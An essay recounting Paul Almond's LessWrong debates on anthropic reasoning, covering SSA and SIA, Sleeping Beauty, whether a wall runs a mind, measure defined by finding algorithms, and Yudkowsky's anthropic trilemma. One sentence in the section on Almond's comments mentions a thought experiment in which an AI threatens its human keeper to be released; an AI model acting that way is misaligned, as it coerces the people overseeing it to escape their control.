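# Paul Almond and the LessWrong debates on anthropic reasoning, 2009–2012

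## Who Paul Almond is and how the essays reached LessWrong

Paul Almond is an independent writer on artificial intelligence, the philosophy of mind and probability who once published his essays on a large personal website. From May 2009, members of LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, argued over some of those essays, and Almond replied there. Most of the arguments began with essays from his series *Minds, Substrate, Measure and Value*. In it, Almond asks when a physical system is running a mind, and whether someone who might be any one of several copies should count the copies when working out probabilities.

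Both questions fall under anthropic reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer, or from which observer one might be.

### The thread of May 2009

The essays reached the forum through steven0461, not Almond. *Taking Occam Seriously* (steven0461, 2009), a single paragraph posted on 29 May, told readers about Almond's site and listed what they would find there. The list included arguments against theism, a defence of Occam's razor (the rule that simpler hypotheses deserve more belief), a possible anthropic explanation of why space has three dimensions, an attempt to say what it means for a mind to be implemented, and "a lot of AI theory that I haven't tried to understand". A physical system implements a program if it counts as running that program.

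Almond noticed the visitors in the site logs, followed them back out of curiosity, and began replying under the name PaulUK. He wrote 13 of the 51 comments in steven0461's thread, the last of them under a new username, PaulAlmond. When Carl Shulman, another member, asked who he was apart from having written the articles, Almond answered that he was just someone interested in the issues, who had worked as a programmer and computing teacher and had no university post. He added that the website Machines Like Us called him an "independent researcher", "which means, I suppose, that I write articles". Shulman thanked him for "enriching the infosphere with some nice work", and nobody in the thread objected to his lack of credentials.

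Vladimir Nesov was less welcoming, and asked what made the essays worth reading compared with all the other "clueless/useless philosophy (of mind)". steven0461 replied that Almond approached these topics through AI and computer science much more than most people who write about them, and that the essays also touched on futurist themes common on LessWrong. steven0461 admitted that many were long, but said some had seemed insightful and carefully argued. But elsewhere in the thread, steven0461 mentioned not having read the articles recently and declined to vouch for their content. SilasBarta read Almond's work most closely. He was excited by the list of topics at first, but after reading the essay on implementation he wrote the thread's top-scoring comment, which argued against it.

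A smaller dispute concerned the essay *What is a Low Level Language*. How simple a hypothesis looks depends on the language it is written in, so anyone who uses Occam's razor formally has to choose a language and justify the choice. Almond wanted one with as little prejudice as possible towards particular uses, and proposed testing two candidate languages against each other without reference to a third language, hardware or physics. The member timtyler saw some merit in the discussion but found it long and repetitive, and doubted that Almond had proved such a language best for the razor. An anonymous critic thought Almond instead needed a language with a particular prejudice, one in which complicated things take long descriptions. The criticism matters beyond this essay because Almond gives a mind more probability weight when a larger share of the possible programs for picking it out of a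 physical system succeed, and that share depends on how the programs are written.

An enthusiastic response also came late, about a year after the post, when Will Newsome found *Occam's Razor Part 7: Hierarchy and Ontology*. He wrote a line of eating noises in capitals and called the essay very relevant to a current line of thought. The essay is now hard to find. Almond's site has gone offline, and the index of archived copies on Reducing Suffering, the writer Brian Tomasik's website, lists the Occam series only up to Part 6.

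The series on minds had three parts when steven0461 linked to it. In the comment that announced the new username, from about 2010, Almond reported working on a Part 4 that would deal with objections from LessWrong members and others. Almond hoped that Part 5 would then extend the argument from minds to a view of the cosmos. Almond repeated the promise in at least two other comments, acknowledging the delay in one of them with "[years!]". Part 4 did appear, and the index at Reducing Suffering lists it, undated, as *The Cosmological Many-Interpretations View*, followed by three more parts, the last called *Convergence on the Mathematical Universe*. Judging by the titles, the cosmology came one part earlier than Almond had planned.

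### Why space has three dimensions

The essay *Why Is Space 3D?* gave the thread a short example of anthropic reasoning. Suppose that universes, or distant regions of one universe, differ in how many dimensions of space they have, and that observers can arise only where there are three. Then everyone who asks why space has three dimensions lives in three, and no deeper law is needed to explain the observation. The argument fails if observers could just as well arise in spaces with more or fewer dimensions, and commenters in the thread disagreed about whether they could.

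In steven0461's thread, timtyler wrote that the essay was not "terribly convincing", and Almond agreed. Almond explained that the articles recorded views held at the time of writing and stayed up when those views changed. Almond still believed that some anthropic explanation would work, and preferred the physicist Max Tegmark's.

Nick Tarleton linked to Tegmark's paper, *On the dimensionality of spacetime*, as a source of reasons to think that life under physical laws like ours needs three dimensions of space and one of time. One of the reasons concerns orbits. In a space of $n$ dimensions gravity spreads out over a surface that grows as $r^{n-1}$, where $r$ is the distance from the star, so the force weakens as

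$$F \propto \frac{1}{r^{\,n-1}}.$$

A planet on a circular orbit recovers from a small nudge only if the force weakens more slowly than $1/r^3$. That requires $n - 1 < 3$, so $n$ can be at most three. In four dimensions or more, the nudged planet falls into its star or drifts away, and nothing gets the steady warmth that evolution took billions of years to use. (Orbits do not exclude two dimensions. A flat world needs a separate argument against it.)

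Timtyler replied first that cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed rule, support self-replicating patterns in two, three and four dimensions, although whether intelligence could evolve in them is a separate question. The second reply was that almost any drastic change to one feature of a life-supporting universe will make it lifeless. For example, the Game of Life, a famous two-dimensional automaton, is full of lifelike patterns that do not survive when the same rule is run in three dimensions. Timtyler thought it would be silly to conclude from this that two is a special number, since lifeless universes are more common than living ones.

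This is a good objection. The orbit calculation holds our laws fixed and varies the number of dimensions, so it shows that our laws and our number of dimensions suit each other. Explaining why we find three dimensions requires a claim about how observers are distributed across all possible laws. The member rwallace offered one with suitable caution, arguing that cellular automata do not select for intelligence, so it is reasonable to conjecture that most observers evolve under laws like ours, and therefore in three dimensions. If the conjecture is right, Tegmark's argument works, but it then depends on how many observers live in universes that nobody has examined, and on the assumption that one should expect to be a typical observer.

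### Two rules for locating oneself, and Sleeping Beauty

People who study anthropic reasoning have tried to state that assumption exactly. They start from self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which observer in the world you are, or about where or when you are. Someone in a building with ten identical rooms can know every physical fact about the building and still not know which room they are in.

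The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells such a person to reason as if drawn at random from the actual observers in some chosen class. It is the centre of Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002), the book that organised the field, according to Reducing Suffering's *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) tells the same person to favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in that person's position they contain. If hypothesis $h$ has prior probability $P(h)$ and contains $N(h)$ such observers, then under SIA

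$$P(h \mid \text{I am in this position}) \propto P(h) \times N(h).$$

The rules give different answers when the number of observers depends on something unknown. Suppose a fair coin decides how many people wake up in identical rooms, one for heads and a hundred for tails, and the chosen class contains only these people. Under SSA, waking in such a room is not evidence for either outcome, because everyone in the class wakes in one whichever way the coin lands. The probability of tails therefore stays at 1/2. Under SIA, tails gets a hundred times the weight of heads, so its probability is 100/101.

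Both answers have problems. SIA lets someone become nearly certain that the universe is crowded without any empirical investigation. SSA gives different results for different reference classes, and no one has a fully satisfying way to choose one. In an essay at Reducing Suffering, Tomasik proposes avoiding this choice by having people think of themselves as all of their copies at once, which would let them rely almost entirely on ordinary prior probabilities.

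The standard test case is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Every waking feels the same to her. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to the coin having landed heads?

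Some philosophers answer 1/2, because Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once however it landed, so she learns nothing from waking. Others answer 1/3, because if the experiment were run a thousand times, there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so the coin would have landed heads in about a third of the wakings. Both groups accept these frequencies, but they disagree about whether her belief in heads should match the proportion of wakings that follow heads or the proportion of tosses that land heads.

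The answer 1/2 has an awkward consequence. Suppose that Beauty divides the tails half evenly between Monday and Tuesday. Her probabilities are then 1/2 for heads and Monday, 1/4 for tails and Monday, and 1/4 for tails and Tuesday. If somebody now tells her that it is Monday, heads rises to

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

But the experimenters could toss the coin on Monday evening, since they don't need the result until Tuesday. Beauty would then be giving odds of two to one in favor of heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. If she instead assigns 1/3 to each of the three possibilities, her probability of heads rises to 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

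If each waking counts as a separate observer, SIA directly gives a probability of 1/3 for heads. SSA's answer depends on the reference class. It is 1/2 if the class contains only the wakings in the experiment. If the class also includes a large number $N$ of moments from the rest of Beauty's life, her chance of being in an experimental waking is $1/(N+1)$ after heads and $2/(N+2)$ after tails. The second chance is almost exactly double the first, so the probability of heads approaches 1/3.

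### Almond's other comments on LessWrong

Almond kept posting as PaulAlmond on many subjects, including several related to anthropic reasoning. The stored list of these comments lacks dates and thread titles, and many entries are cut off after a few lines, so their order is mostly unknown.

In one comment, Almond applied the Doomsday argument to cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine will revive them. According to the Doomsday argument, if trillions of people are still to come, we are surprisingly early in the sequence of all humans, so our position is evidence that humanity will end sooner. Almond asked why the same logic should not apply within one life. If cryonics will give its customers enormously long lives, almost all their moments of experience lie in the far future, and it is surprising that they are having such an early one now. In a life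 of a million years, a randomly drawn moment has a 1 in 12,500 chance of falling in the first eighty years. A customer who reasons by SSA over moments should therefore count the present as strong evidence that the revival will fail. Almond took no position and mentioned having at least one answer in mind. SIA provides an answer, because it favours the long life in proportion to its number of moments, which cancels the factor of 12,500.

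Other comments concern simulations. In one, Almond imagines deciding whether to press a button that starts a computer simulating a huge number of conscious beings, and suggests that a person might in a sense be "choosing" whether or not to be in a simulation. The idea depends on evidential decision theory, under which the best act is the one that gives the best evidence of a good outcome, even if it does not cause that outcome. If beings in simulations face the same decision and tend to decide alike, pressing the button is evidence that one is among them. Almond also wrote a version in which an AI threatens its human keeper in order to be released. The only date in the list comes from a comment defending evidential decision theory, with what Almond called "fairly major qualifications". It cites two of Almond's own essays as accessed on 9 October 2010, so Almond wrote it then or later. In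 another comment, Almond supposes that reality is very large, and that someone stops a simulation and somebody elsewhere happens to start another where it left off. Almond asks whether the second person has averted the harm of stopping the first simulation.

Almond also used self-location to defend induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. He began with a class of possible worlds we might be in and removed those that clearly conflict with what we have seen, such as worlds where the sun has never risen. How one builds the class matters as much here as it does for SSA. He argued that assembling worlds bit by bit, like adding pixels to an image, introduces a very specific assumption.

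Almond was also a firm supporter of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. When members worried that new worlds came from nowhere, Almond replied that there is only ever one wavefunction, "sliced more thinly" as its parts stop interacting, with each part taking a share of the total probability. Almond called that share "measure" and used the same word for the weight of a mind. Almond wrote in another comment that copies of a mind cannot all count equally, because how a physical system implements a mind affects the mind's measure. When a member objected that what a system computes depends on who is interpreting it, Almond pointed out that the philosopher John Searle had made the same argument, and added that even if it is right, some computations can still be found under more interpretations than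 others.

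## When does a physical system run a mind?

The objection that a system computes only what somebody reads into it has an extreme form. In 1990 Searle argued that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. A wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements should match the steps of the program one for one. If such a match is enough to run a program, the wall runs WordStar, and a big enough wall runs every program, including any program that amounts to a mind. In steven0461's thread, the member gjm pointed out that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a clearer and more rigorous version of the argument in 1988, in *Representation and Reality*.

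A match of this kind is easy to produce. The program passes through states $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, and the wall passes through states $w_1, w_2, \ldots, w_n$ at successive moments. A table can pair $w_1$ with $p_1$, $w_2$ with $p_2$ and so on. Because the molecules practically never return to the same arrangement, the table doesn't have to pair one wall state with two different program states. Anyone who uses the table to interpret the wall sees WordStar running. With a different table, they would see a chess program in the same molecules.

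About ten weeks before the thread, Almond (2009) asked Searle about the wall in *John Searle*, an interview for Machines Like Us. Searle did not think the wall was a serious problem. He wanted the definition to include causal relations, so that a program gives its machine powers it would otherwise lack. This helps because the table covers only what the wall did, not what it would have done if someone had pressed a different key. A PC running WordStar would have displayed a different letter. Searle worried more that even the PC computes only relative to the people who interpret its voltages. He concluded that computation is not a natural feature of the world and so cannot be what makes a brain conscious.

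### Almond's answer

Almond told the thread that he accepts "universal realizability", the idea that any physical system can be read as running any program, "at face value". He did not adopt Searle's solution to the problem it raises.

In his interview, Almond explained the problem by analogy with a story. A Harry Potter paperback holds the story as ink, and a reader needs rules to get it out, such as the alphabet and the order of the pages. A computer's memory can hold the same story encrypted. Most people would agree that the story is in there, although no particular electron belongs to a word on page 26. But if decryption is allowed, the atoms of a desk also contain the story, under a sufficiently contrived reading. One could even invent a language in which the whole desk is a single symbol meaning the complete text. People can accept that a story's existence depends on its readers, but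 a mind's existence surely doesn't depend on interpretation, since each of us is conscious however other people interpret our brains.

Almond begins by arguing that to identify which mind a brain runs, one must apply a procedure, called a finding algorithm, to its physical states. The algorithm for a brain is presumably far shorter than the one for a wall, but both systems need one, so nobody can dismiss the mind in the wall merely because finding it takes an algorithm.

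Almond questioned whether we can dismiss a mind because the algorithm needed to find it is too long. He imagined a mind and its virtual world as a single piece of software that gradually encrypts itself. Each stage makes the mind slightly harder to detect, and the stages never end. (Cryptographers can run programs on data that stay encrypted throughout, so the idea has some basis in practice.) Almond thought it arbitrary to pick any stage as the one where the mind ceases to exist. If the mind instead fades, existing less and less fully, he wanted to know what the fading would be like for the mind. This is hard to answer, because the underlying program goes through the same steps as before.

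Almond therefore accepts every interpretation of a physical system. In his view, the wall does run WordStar, and it also runs minds, but those minds have very little measure. He defines a mind's measure in terms of the proportion of all possible finding algorithms that pick out that mind or something like it, so a mind that only a long and peculiar algorithm can find has a tiny measure.

### SilasBarta's objections

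SilasBarta thought there was no problem to solve. He wrote that a random wall matches a program only if the interpretation keeps growing. Each further second of WordStar needs new entries in the interpretation table, and somebody has to run WordStar to know what they should be. That makes the interpreter the algorithm and the wall background noise. By contrast, a PC's monitor, keyboard and graphics card translate its internal states in the same way for as long as it runs.

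Almond replied that the system need not be random, since a forced interpretation might rely on real structure in something that nobody would call a computer. He added that we might only want to say that a computation ran for ten seconds, for which a fixed interpretation is enough, however complex. A finite run does need only a finite table, but the table's growth still matters. Suppose that every extra bit in the shortest finding algorithm halves a mind's measure, and that each second of experience we read out of the wall adds a thousand bits to the table. Each extra second then divides the mind's measure by $2^{1000}$. A mind running on the PC doesn't lose measure this way. Almond could therefore have accepted SilasBarta's distinction and used it to explain why we shouldn't expect to be minds in walls.

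When Almond asked where to draw the line, SilasBarta answered with mutual information. The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the number of bits by which learning one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Here $H(X)$ is the initial uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after one learns $Y$. Suppose $X$ is the product of two large numbers that nobody has yet multiplied by hand. Reading the memory of a PC that has just multiplied them removes the uncertainty, while staring at a wall doesn't reduce it. On SilasBarta's test, a system at least partly implements an algorithm if learning the system's states reduces your uncertainty about the algorithm's results.

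Almond had considered this in the 1990s and thought it correct, but he gave it up because a brain needs a finding algorithm too. If needing one makes the wall's mind partial, then human minds are also slightly partial, or as Almond put it, "not all there". The self-encrypting mind is a further problem for the test. If its key is random and as long as the data, someone can learn everything about the mind from the scrambled states with the key but nothing without it, so mutual information gives different results for the same machine depending on whether the key is known.

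SilasBarta also suggested asking whether the interpreter is longer than the program it finds. steven0461 thought that this put an unreasonable jump at one level of complexity. Almond agreed, and asked whether a mind that corresponds to a program of $10^{21}$ bits would be conscious if a program of $10^{21}$ bits could find it, but cease to exist if the finding took $10^{21}+1$. SilasBarta answered with Occam's razor. If you need that many bits to extract a program you already know, it is simpler to conclude that you wrote a program one bit too long than that you discovered a natural mind. He argued that we call something a computer because it saves us from doing the calculation separately, and asked what Almond would think of a "computer" sold on the condition that the buyer check every answer by hand.

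Almond said he would want his money back, but he would also want it back if the checking took $10^{21}-1$ bits, and would have complained long before the number got near that size. There is no sudden point at which the machine becomes useless. He also read the razor differently, as a limit on what we accept as existing intrinsically, not on how much follows from it. For the same reason, he did not count the razor against many-worlds.

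Almond is right about the extra bit, but his argument proves less than he needed. No single grain of sand separates a heap from a non-heap, but heaps still exist, and a single grain is still not a heap. SilasBarta could likewise say that brains clearly run minds, walls clearly don't, and some cases in between are unclear.

Almond had a reply to this as well, because probabilities seem to need something more definite than a vague boundary. Suppose you might be either of two simulations, one about to see a red ball and the other a blue one, and someone keeps encrypting the second. If you rule out being the encrypted one at some stage, you need a cut-off. If you only think it less and less likely that you are the encrypted one, Almond says you have "effectively agreed" with him. But I think you could instead become less and less sure that the encrypted program is conscious at all.

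 Its chance of being you would then fall smoothly without any appeal to measure.

*The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness* (Leuenberger, 2021), a later essay with a similar theory, distinguishes two readings of a small number. It might mean that a mind is probably not conscious, or that the mind is conscious in a small quantity. Leuenberger prefers the second reading because the first allows for a person who mistakenly believes they are conscious.

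### Findable by whom?

The member loqi objected on different grounds. Almond had said that some minds have more measure because there are more ways to find them, and loqi asked, "More ways for who to find you?" An observer too far away for light from the wall to reach them can learn nothing about it with any algorithm. A mind that encrypts itself might also share the key with a few friends, who could then find it easily while everyone else had no hope of doing so. Loqi also could not see what "existing less" would change for the mind itself.

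Almond agreed that it would change nothing for the mind, because measure matters only statistically. If you could exist in one of two ways, and one had a thousand times the measure of the other, you should think it more likely that you are in the first, but both would feel the same. The mind also doesn't need anyone to be able to observe it. The algorithms that count are those that could pick the mind out in principle, so a mind sealed in a machine with no input or output loses nothing by being isolated.

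As an illustration, take two situations that are equally likely before we consider measure, and in which you would have the same experiences. In the second, someone has encrypted your mind so heavily that its measure has halved ten times. The odds that you are in the first situation are then

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times m}{\tfrac12 \times m/2^{10}} = 2^{10} = 1{,}024 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of about 99.9%. The calculation has the same form as SIA, with measure in place of the number of observers.

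loqi found this close to a tautology, and the arithmetic indeed doesn't explain why a mind that more algorithms could find should be more likely to be yours. Nobody will ever run most of those algorithms. Almond's reason is a bold claim about what exists: every interpretation that an algorithm could make of an object is an object in its own right. More ways to find you are then, in his words, almost like "more minds". He accepted a comparison with Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which scattered bits of reality fit together in different ways to make different universes. Egan needs a universe to scramble, however, and Almond thought his own view could do without one, since an algorithm can produce an object from no data at all. A reader who rejects this picture of existence can say that an encrypted mind is one mind in an awkward format, and that it counts as much as any other.

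### Adding up the algorithms

Even a reader who accepts the picture has to repair the definition. There are infinitely many possible finding algorithms, and a proportion of an infinite set has no fixed value until someone says how to count. Half of the whole numbers seem to be even, but if we list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one, the share of even numbers settles at a third. (Almond's phrase "something like it" also needs a rule for how alike two minds must be.)

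The usual repair is to give short programs more weight. The programmer Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA*, which sets out a related theory, defines the measure of a string of bits as the probability that a given universal computer will output it when fed a random program. If a fair coin picks each bit, a particular program $f$ of length $|f|$ turns up with probability $2^{-|f|}$. Applied to Almond's definition, this gives mind $M$ in physical system $S$ the measure

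$$m(M, S) = \sum_{f:\, f(S) = M} 2^{-|f|}.$$

The sum stays finite as long as no valid program is the beginning of another. If every successful algorithm needs one more bit, the total halves, so the ten halvings in the illustration correspond to ten extra bits.

With these weights, SilasBarta's comparison of lengths does matter. Some finding algorithms ignore the wall and compute the mind from scratch. If the shortest of them has $K$ bits, the mind has a measure of at least $2^{-K}$ in every physical system, whatever its molecules are doing. An interpreter that uses the wall and has $K+1$ bits adds only half as much as that one program. As Almond said, the extra bit makes no sharp difference, but around that length the wall stops making much difference to the measure, which is roughly what SilasBarta had been arguing.

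A harder problem is that the length of a program depends on the language. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another if a translator is put in front of it, so the shortest lengths differ by at most a constant $c$, the length of the longer translator. Measures can therefore differ by a factor of up to $2^c$. This does limited harm in ordinary science, because observations accumulate and eventually outweigh a bad choice of language. But when two minds have identical experiences, no observation can favour one over the other, so the effect of the choice persists.

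In Leuenberger's main example, a philosopher stands in a room with two doors, unable to tell whether they are the original or a simulation. The red door leads the original to a large reward and the simulation to death by torture. The blue door leads the original to poverty and the simulation to a painless end. Leuenberger argues that finding a mind in software takes a longer program, because the program must extract the neurons from many layers of code. If the difference is $\delta$ bits, the odds in favour of being the original are $2^{\delta}$ to 1, so only 20 bits gives about a million to one, and the philosopher chooses the red door. I would not choose it on the basis of this argument, because 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary program text, and a language with a short built-in command for reading brain simulations could reverse the odds.

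Almond planned to find an unprejudiced language by testing candidates in pairs. He did not specify the test in the thread, but one could, for instance, write a translator in each direction and compare their lengths. If language B has many special-purpose commands, describing B in language A takes a long program, while describing A in B may take a short one, which suggests that A is more neutral. A command for reading brain simulations would count against a language in such a test. The comparisons might not always produce a single winner, and two languages that tied could still give program lengths that differ by 20 bits.

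The anonymous critic in steven0461's thread thought, judging by Almond's own description, that he really wanted a prejudice that makes complicated things take long descriptions. The critic wrote that programmers call a language "low level" because it is far from how humans think, and that moving away from human thinking removes only human prejudice. Almond regarded the dispute over the name as largely semantic. Aiming for the prejudice the critic described would not rescue measure, because we would already have to know which readings of a brain or a wall are complicated, which the language was supposed to determine.

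### Weighting observers by description length

Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety, reached a similar position by different reasoning. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano (2011) proposed that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the length of the description needed to specify it. He thought the shortest description of a human's experience first gives the laws of the universe and then specifies where in it to find the person's thoughts. The second part corresponds to Almond's finding algorithm. Christiano also counts the length of the universe's description, while Almond takes the physical system as given.

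Both theories make the substrate matter. Christiano considers a simulation on a computer two atoms thick, which someone splits into two computers, each one atom thick. If a description of the thick computer takes $\ell$ bits and each thin one takes an extra bit to say which half is meant, the total weight after the split is

$$2 \times 2^{-(\ell+1)} = 2^{-\ell},$$

the same as before. There is no need to decide at what moment one mind became two. The price is that a thick computer counts for more than a thin one running the same program, and Christiano gave up substrate independence, the view that only the program matters, without regret.

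Christiano added a note saying that Wei Dai had already proposed the same idea. *UDASSA*, a wiki page named after Dai's theory, suggests that Christiano reinvented it. Neither Christiano's post nor Leuenberger's reference list mentions Almond, so the resemblance is not evidence that Almond influenced them. Dai told Christiano that he had abandoned the approach for updateless decision theory, which chooses the best overall policy without assigning probabilities to which observer one is. Commenters on Christiano's post also raised the language problem, and he replied that he had no idea how to choose a notion of complexity.

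The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later criticised this way of weighting observers at length. He granted it one advantage, which is that it can handle infinitely many observers. Probability can't be spread equally over them, but weights that shrink fast enough add up to a finite total. He found it hard to believe, though, that the length of a description should have any bearing on who you are. In one example, you wake once in Room 1 and once in Room 2, with no memory of the other waking. If the shortest description of you includes the room number in binary, Room 2 needs an extra digit, and on the machine he uses each digit cuts the weight to a third. You should then be 75% confident of being in Room 1, and should accept a bet that pays $30 there and costs $70 in Room 2, since it is worth $5 on average. But you wake in both rooms, so you lose $40 every round.

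Almond is not known to have discussed such a bet, but his measure implies that similar bets are worth taking. If an ordinary mind is in one room and a lightly encrypted twin is in the other, each should bet on being the ordinary one, and the encrypted twin would lose $70. Almond could answer that there is in some sense more of the ordinary mind, so more of you wins than loses. That answer depends entirely on his claim that unread interpretations exist.

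Carlsmith also complained that nobody knows which description is the shortest, and that people who use the theory tend to imagine one that gives the answers they already wanted. This ignorance is partly unavoidable, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given output. Even in an agreed language, there is no sure way to calculate the exact measure of a brain, or of whatever mind is in Searle's wall.

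## Do copies of a mind count? Sleeping Beauty and the anthropic trilemma

Almond's theory suggests that duplication affects probability, because more algorithms can presumably find a mind that runs on a million machines than one that runs on a single machine. His first essay on the subject asked how likely you are to be in Computer A, B or C. In steven0461's thread, loqi answered that the question has no meaning as long as the simulations are identical. The machines all run the same mind, which has no location of its own, so A, B and C are not separate possibilities to divide probability between.

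Almond replied with a case in which the copies have different futures.

### A billion red balls and one blue

Suppose you know that you are a simulated copy of a person. A billion computers are running identical simulations in which you are about to open a box and see a red ball. One more computer is running a simulation that feels the same so far, but its box holds a blue ball. How strongly should you expect to see a blue ball?

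If every running copy counts, the probability of blue is $1/(10^9+1)$, or about one in a billion. If duplicates don't count, there are only two programs to consider and the probability is 1/2. Almond thought you should expect red, and he gave loqi three arguments against 1/2.

One objection is that tiny differences would greatly change the answer. Suppose an engineer changes an irrelevant bit in one of the red machines. There are now three distinct programs, two of them red, so the probability of blue drops to 1/3. After the engineer has changed $k$ red machines, each in a different way, it is $1/(k+2)$. When only one red machine is left unchanged, the probability is $1/(10^9+1)$, the same as if every machine had been counted separately from the start, and none of the copies could have noticed anything. loqi had read this objection in Almond's essay and was not bothered by the "strange" conclusion.

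Almond also argued that programs have no clear boundaries. Any physical system trivially simulates itself, so one could count the room containing a computer as part of the program. No two rooms are exactly alike, so no two programs would be either. His last argument applies the same idea inside the machine. A switch might be at 11.964 volts in one computer and 11.985 volts in another while representing the same binary digit. Almond called the usual practice of treating the digits as the program "just a preferred interpretation".

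The arguments about rooms and voltages will not persuade someone who counts experiences instead of programs, since an extra 0.021 volts changes nothing that anybody sees. loqi complained that if every physical difference makes a new program, little is left of the concept of identity. But the argument from tiny differences also applies to counting experiences. If the designers hang a different random number on the wall of each virtual room, there are a billion and one distinct experiences, but the copies learn nothing about the balls from the numbers. It would be odd if adding these numbers turned an even chance into near-certainty.

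loqi did not want to defend 1/2 either. It makes sense as a default for two outcomes when only one of them will happen, but here both will. If the experiences of all the copies belong to the person who existed before the copying, that person is certain to see a red ball and certain to see a blue one, so the question seems meaningless. Almond answered that the copying is already over: you know that you are one of the copies, but not which. loqi agreed that this addressed the objection more precisely, but still expected to experience both colours, since nothing distinguishes the copies' experiences until the box opens. Almond also suggested that a visitor from outside might log in to the computers, and that one could ask how likely you are to meet the visitor. loqi thought this was the same problem, with both outcomes again guaranteed.

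However, a copy cannot decide what to do just from knowing that both outcomes will happen. Suppose each copy can pay \$1 for a ticket that returns \$3 if the ball is blue. If the probability of blue is 1/2, the ticket is worth \$1.50, so every copy should buy one. A billion copies then lose a dollar each, and one copy gains two dollars. Someone who rejects the question about probability still has to buy the ticket or refuse it, and the choice depends on how much a billion identical losses matter.

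### The anthropic trilemma

Four months after the thread began, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, posted *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009), a puzzle that depends on the same question. He asks whether someone who runs redundantly on three processors gets three times as much weight as someone who runs on one. He supposes so, because the alternative causes trouble in a very large universe. Somewhere in such a universe, matter will by chance form a brain just like yours, with false memories of your life, which physicists call a Boltzmann brain. You can dismiss the possibility that you are one if ordinary brains vastly outnumber them, but if the number of copies doesn't count, a single Boltzmann brain gets as much weight as all the ordinary ones together.

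Yudkowsky then describes a way to win the lottery. You are a computer program, and you buy a ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. The draw is a quantum event, so under many-worlds your ticket wins in some branch. Your computer suspends you before the draw. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes you. If it wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of you and wakes them for ten seconds so that they experience winning. It then suspends the copies, merges them into one program and restarts it. The computer merges two identical programs by comparing them bit by bit and keeping one version, deleting the whole program if it finds a difference.

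If copies count, the odds of seeing a win when you wake are

$$\frac{10^{-9} \times 10^{12}}{(1-10^{-9}) \times 1} \approx 1{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

You should therefore be about 99.9% sure of seeing a win. After the merger there is only one winner again, so the same calculation gives a chance of one in a billion. But the merger doesn't feel like anything, and anyone who has just experienced winning will go on remembering it.

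Despite its title, "The Anthropic Trilemma" lists five possible responses. The simplest is to accept that the trick works, and that people can use a little computing power to steer their experience into the branches they like, without anyone else being able to detect it. Yudkowsky was reluctant to believe in such "anthropic psychic powers".

Bostrom suggested to him that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This agrees with the counts at both times but breaks a basic law of probability. If $W_5$ and $W_{15}$ mean that you experience being a winner at each time, and $L_5$ means that you experience having lost at five seconds, then

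$$P(W_{15}) = P(W_{15} \mid W_5)\,P(W_5) + P(W_{15} \mid L_5)\,P(L_5) \approx 1 \times 0.999 + 0 \times 0.001 = 0.999,$$

whereas Bostrom's answer makes $P(W_{15})$ one in a billion.

You could also deny that there is any fact about which future experiences will be yours. On this view, in five seconds one person will have Yudkowsky's memories and another will have Britney Spears's, and it is meaningless to say that the present Yudkowsky continues as the first. Yudkowsky found this hard to accept, because a selfish person who believed it could jump off a cliff "knowing smugly" that somebody else would hit the ground.

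The fourth response is to deny that extra copies add weight, as people do when they answer 1/2 in the ball case. Besides raising the problem of Boltzmann brains, Yudkowsky objected that the trick might still work if each of the trillion copies saw a slightly different scene and forgot the difference before the merger. This objection is close to Almond's argument from tiny differences.

Finally, you could look to quantum mechanics, where the puzzle doesn't arise. When a quantum event splits you into a trillion versions, those versions divide your original measure, and if they merge, their shares add up to the same total. Yudkowsky couldn't see how a similar rule would apply to computers, since anyone can add or remove processors.

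### Where Almond's rule leads

Almond is not known to have commented on the trilemma, although surviving copies of the discussion omit many names. But he had already answered the question about three processors. He wrote in the first essay, as quoted by loqi, that the more redundancy an implementation of you has, the more likely it is that the implementation "is causing your experiences".

It is less clear that three processors give exactly three times the weight. Almond told loqi that there are "no absolute numbers" of minds, and that we should think in terms of density. Suppose we again weight a finding algorithm of $n$ bits by $2^{-n}$. If every algorithm has to give a machine's coordinates, and all coordinates take equally many bits, a billion red machines get a billion times the weight of one blue machine. But suppose the blue machine is alone in one building, the red ones fill another,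 and the two buildings are equally easy to describe. Once an algorithm has found the right building, it needs about 30 more bits to pick out a particular red machine, and none to pick out the blue one. Together the red machines then have $10^9 \times 2^{-30} \approx 0.93$ times the weight of the blue one, so the probability of red is nearly back to 1/2. Almond is not known to have dealt with this difficulty. The ball case works as he intended only if the finding algorithms locate machines by something like coordinates of equal length.

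If they do, his rule gives Yudkowsky's odds, both during the ten seconds and after the merger. The law of probability survives if the merger counts as a loss. Just before it, the winners have 99.9% of the total measure and the loser has 0.1%. The merger keeps one trillionth of the winners' measure and all of the loser's, so the odds of being a winner afterwards are

$$\frac{0.999 \times 10^{-12}}{0.001} \approx 10^{-9} \text{ to } 1.$$

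The drawback is that a winner should expect, in effect, to be among those who don't survive. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post made similar arguments, and he agreed that the trilemma would disappear if nobody could merge people without killing them.

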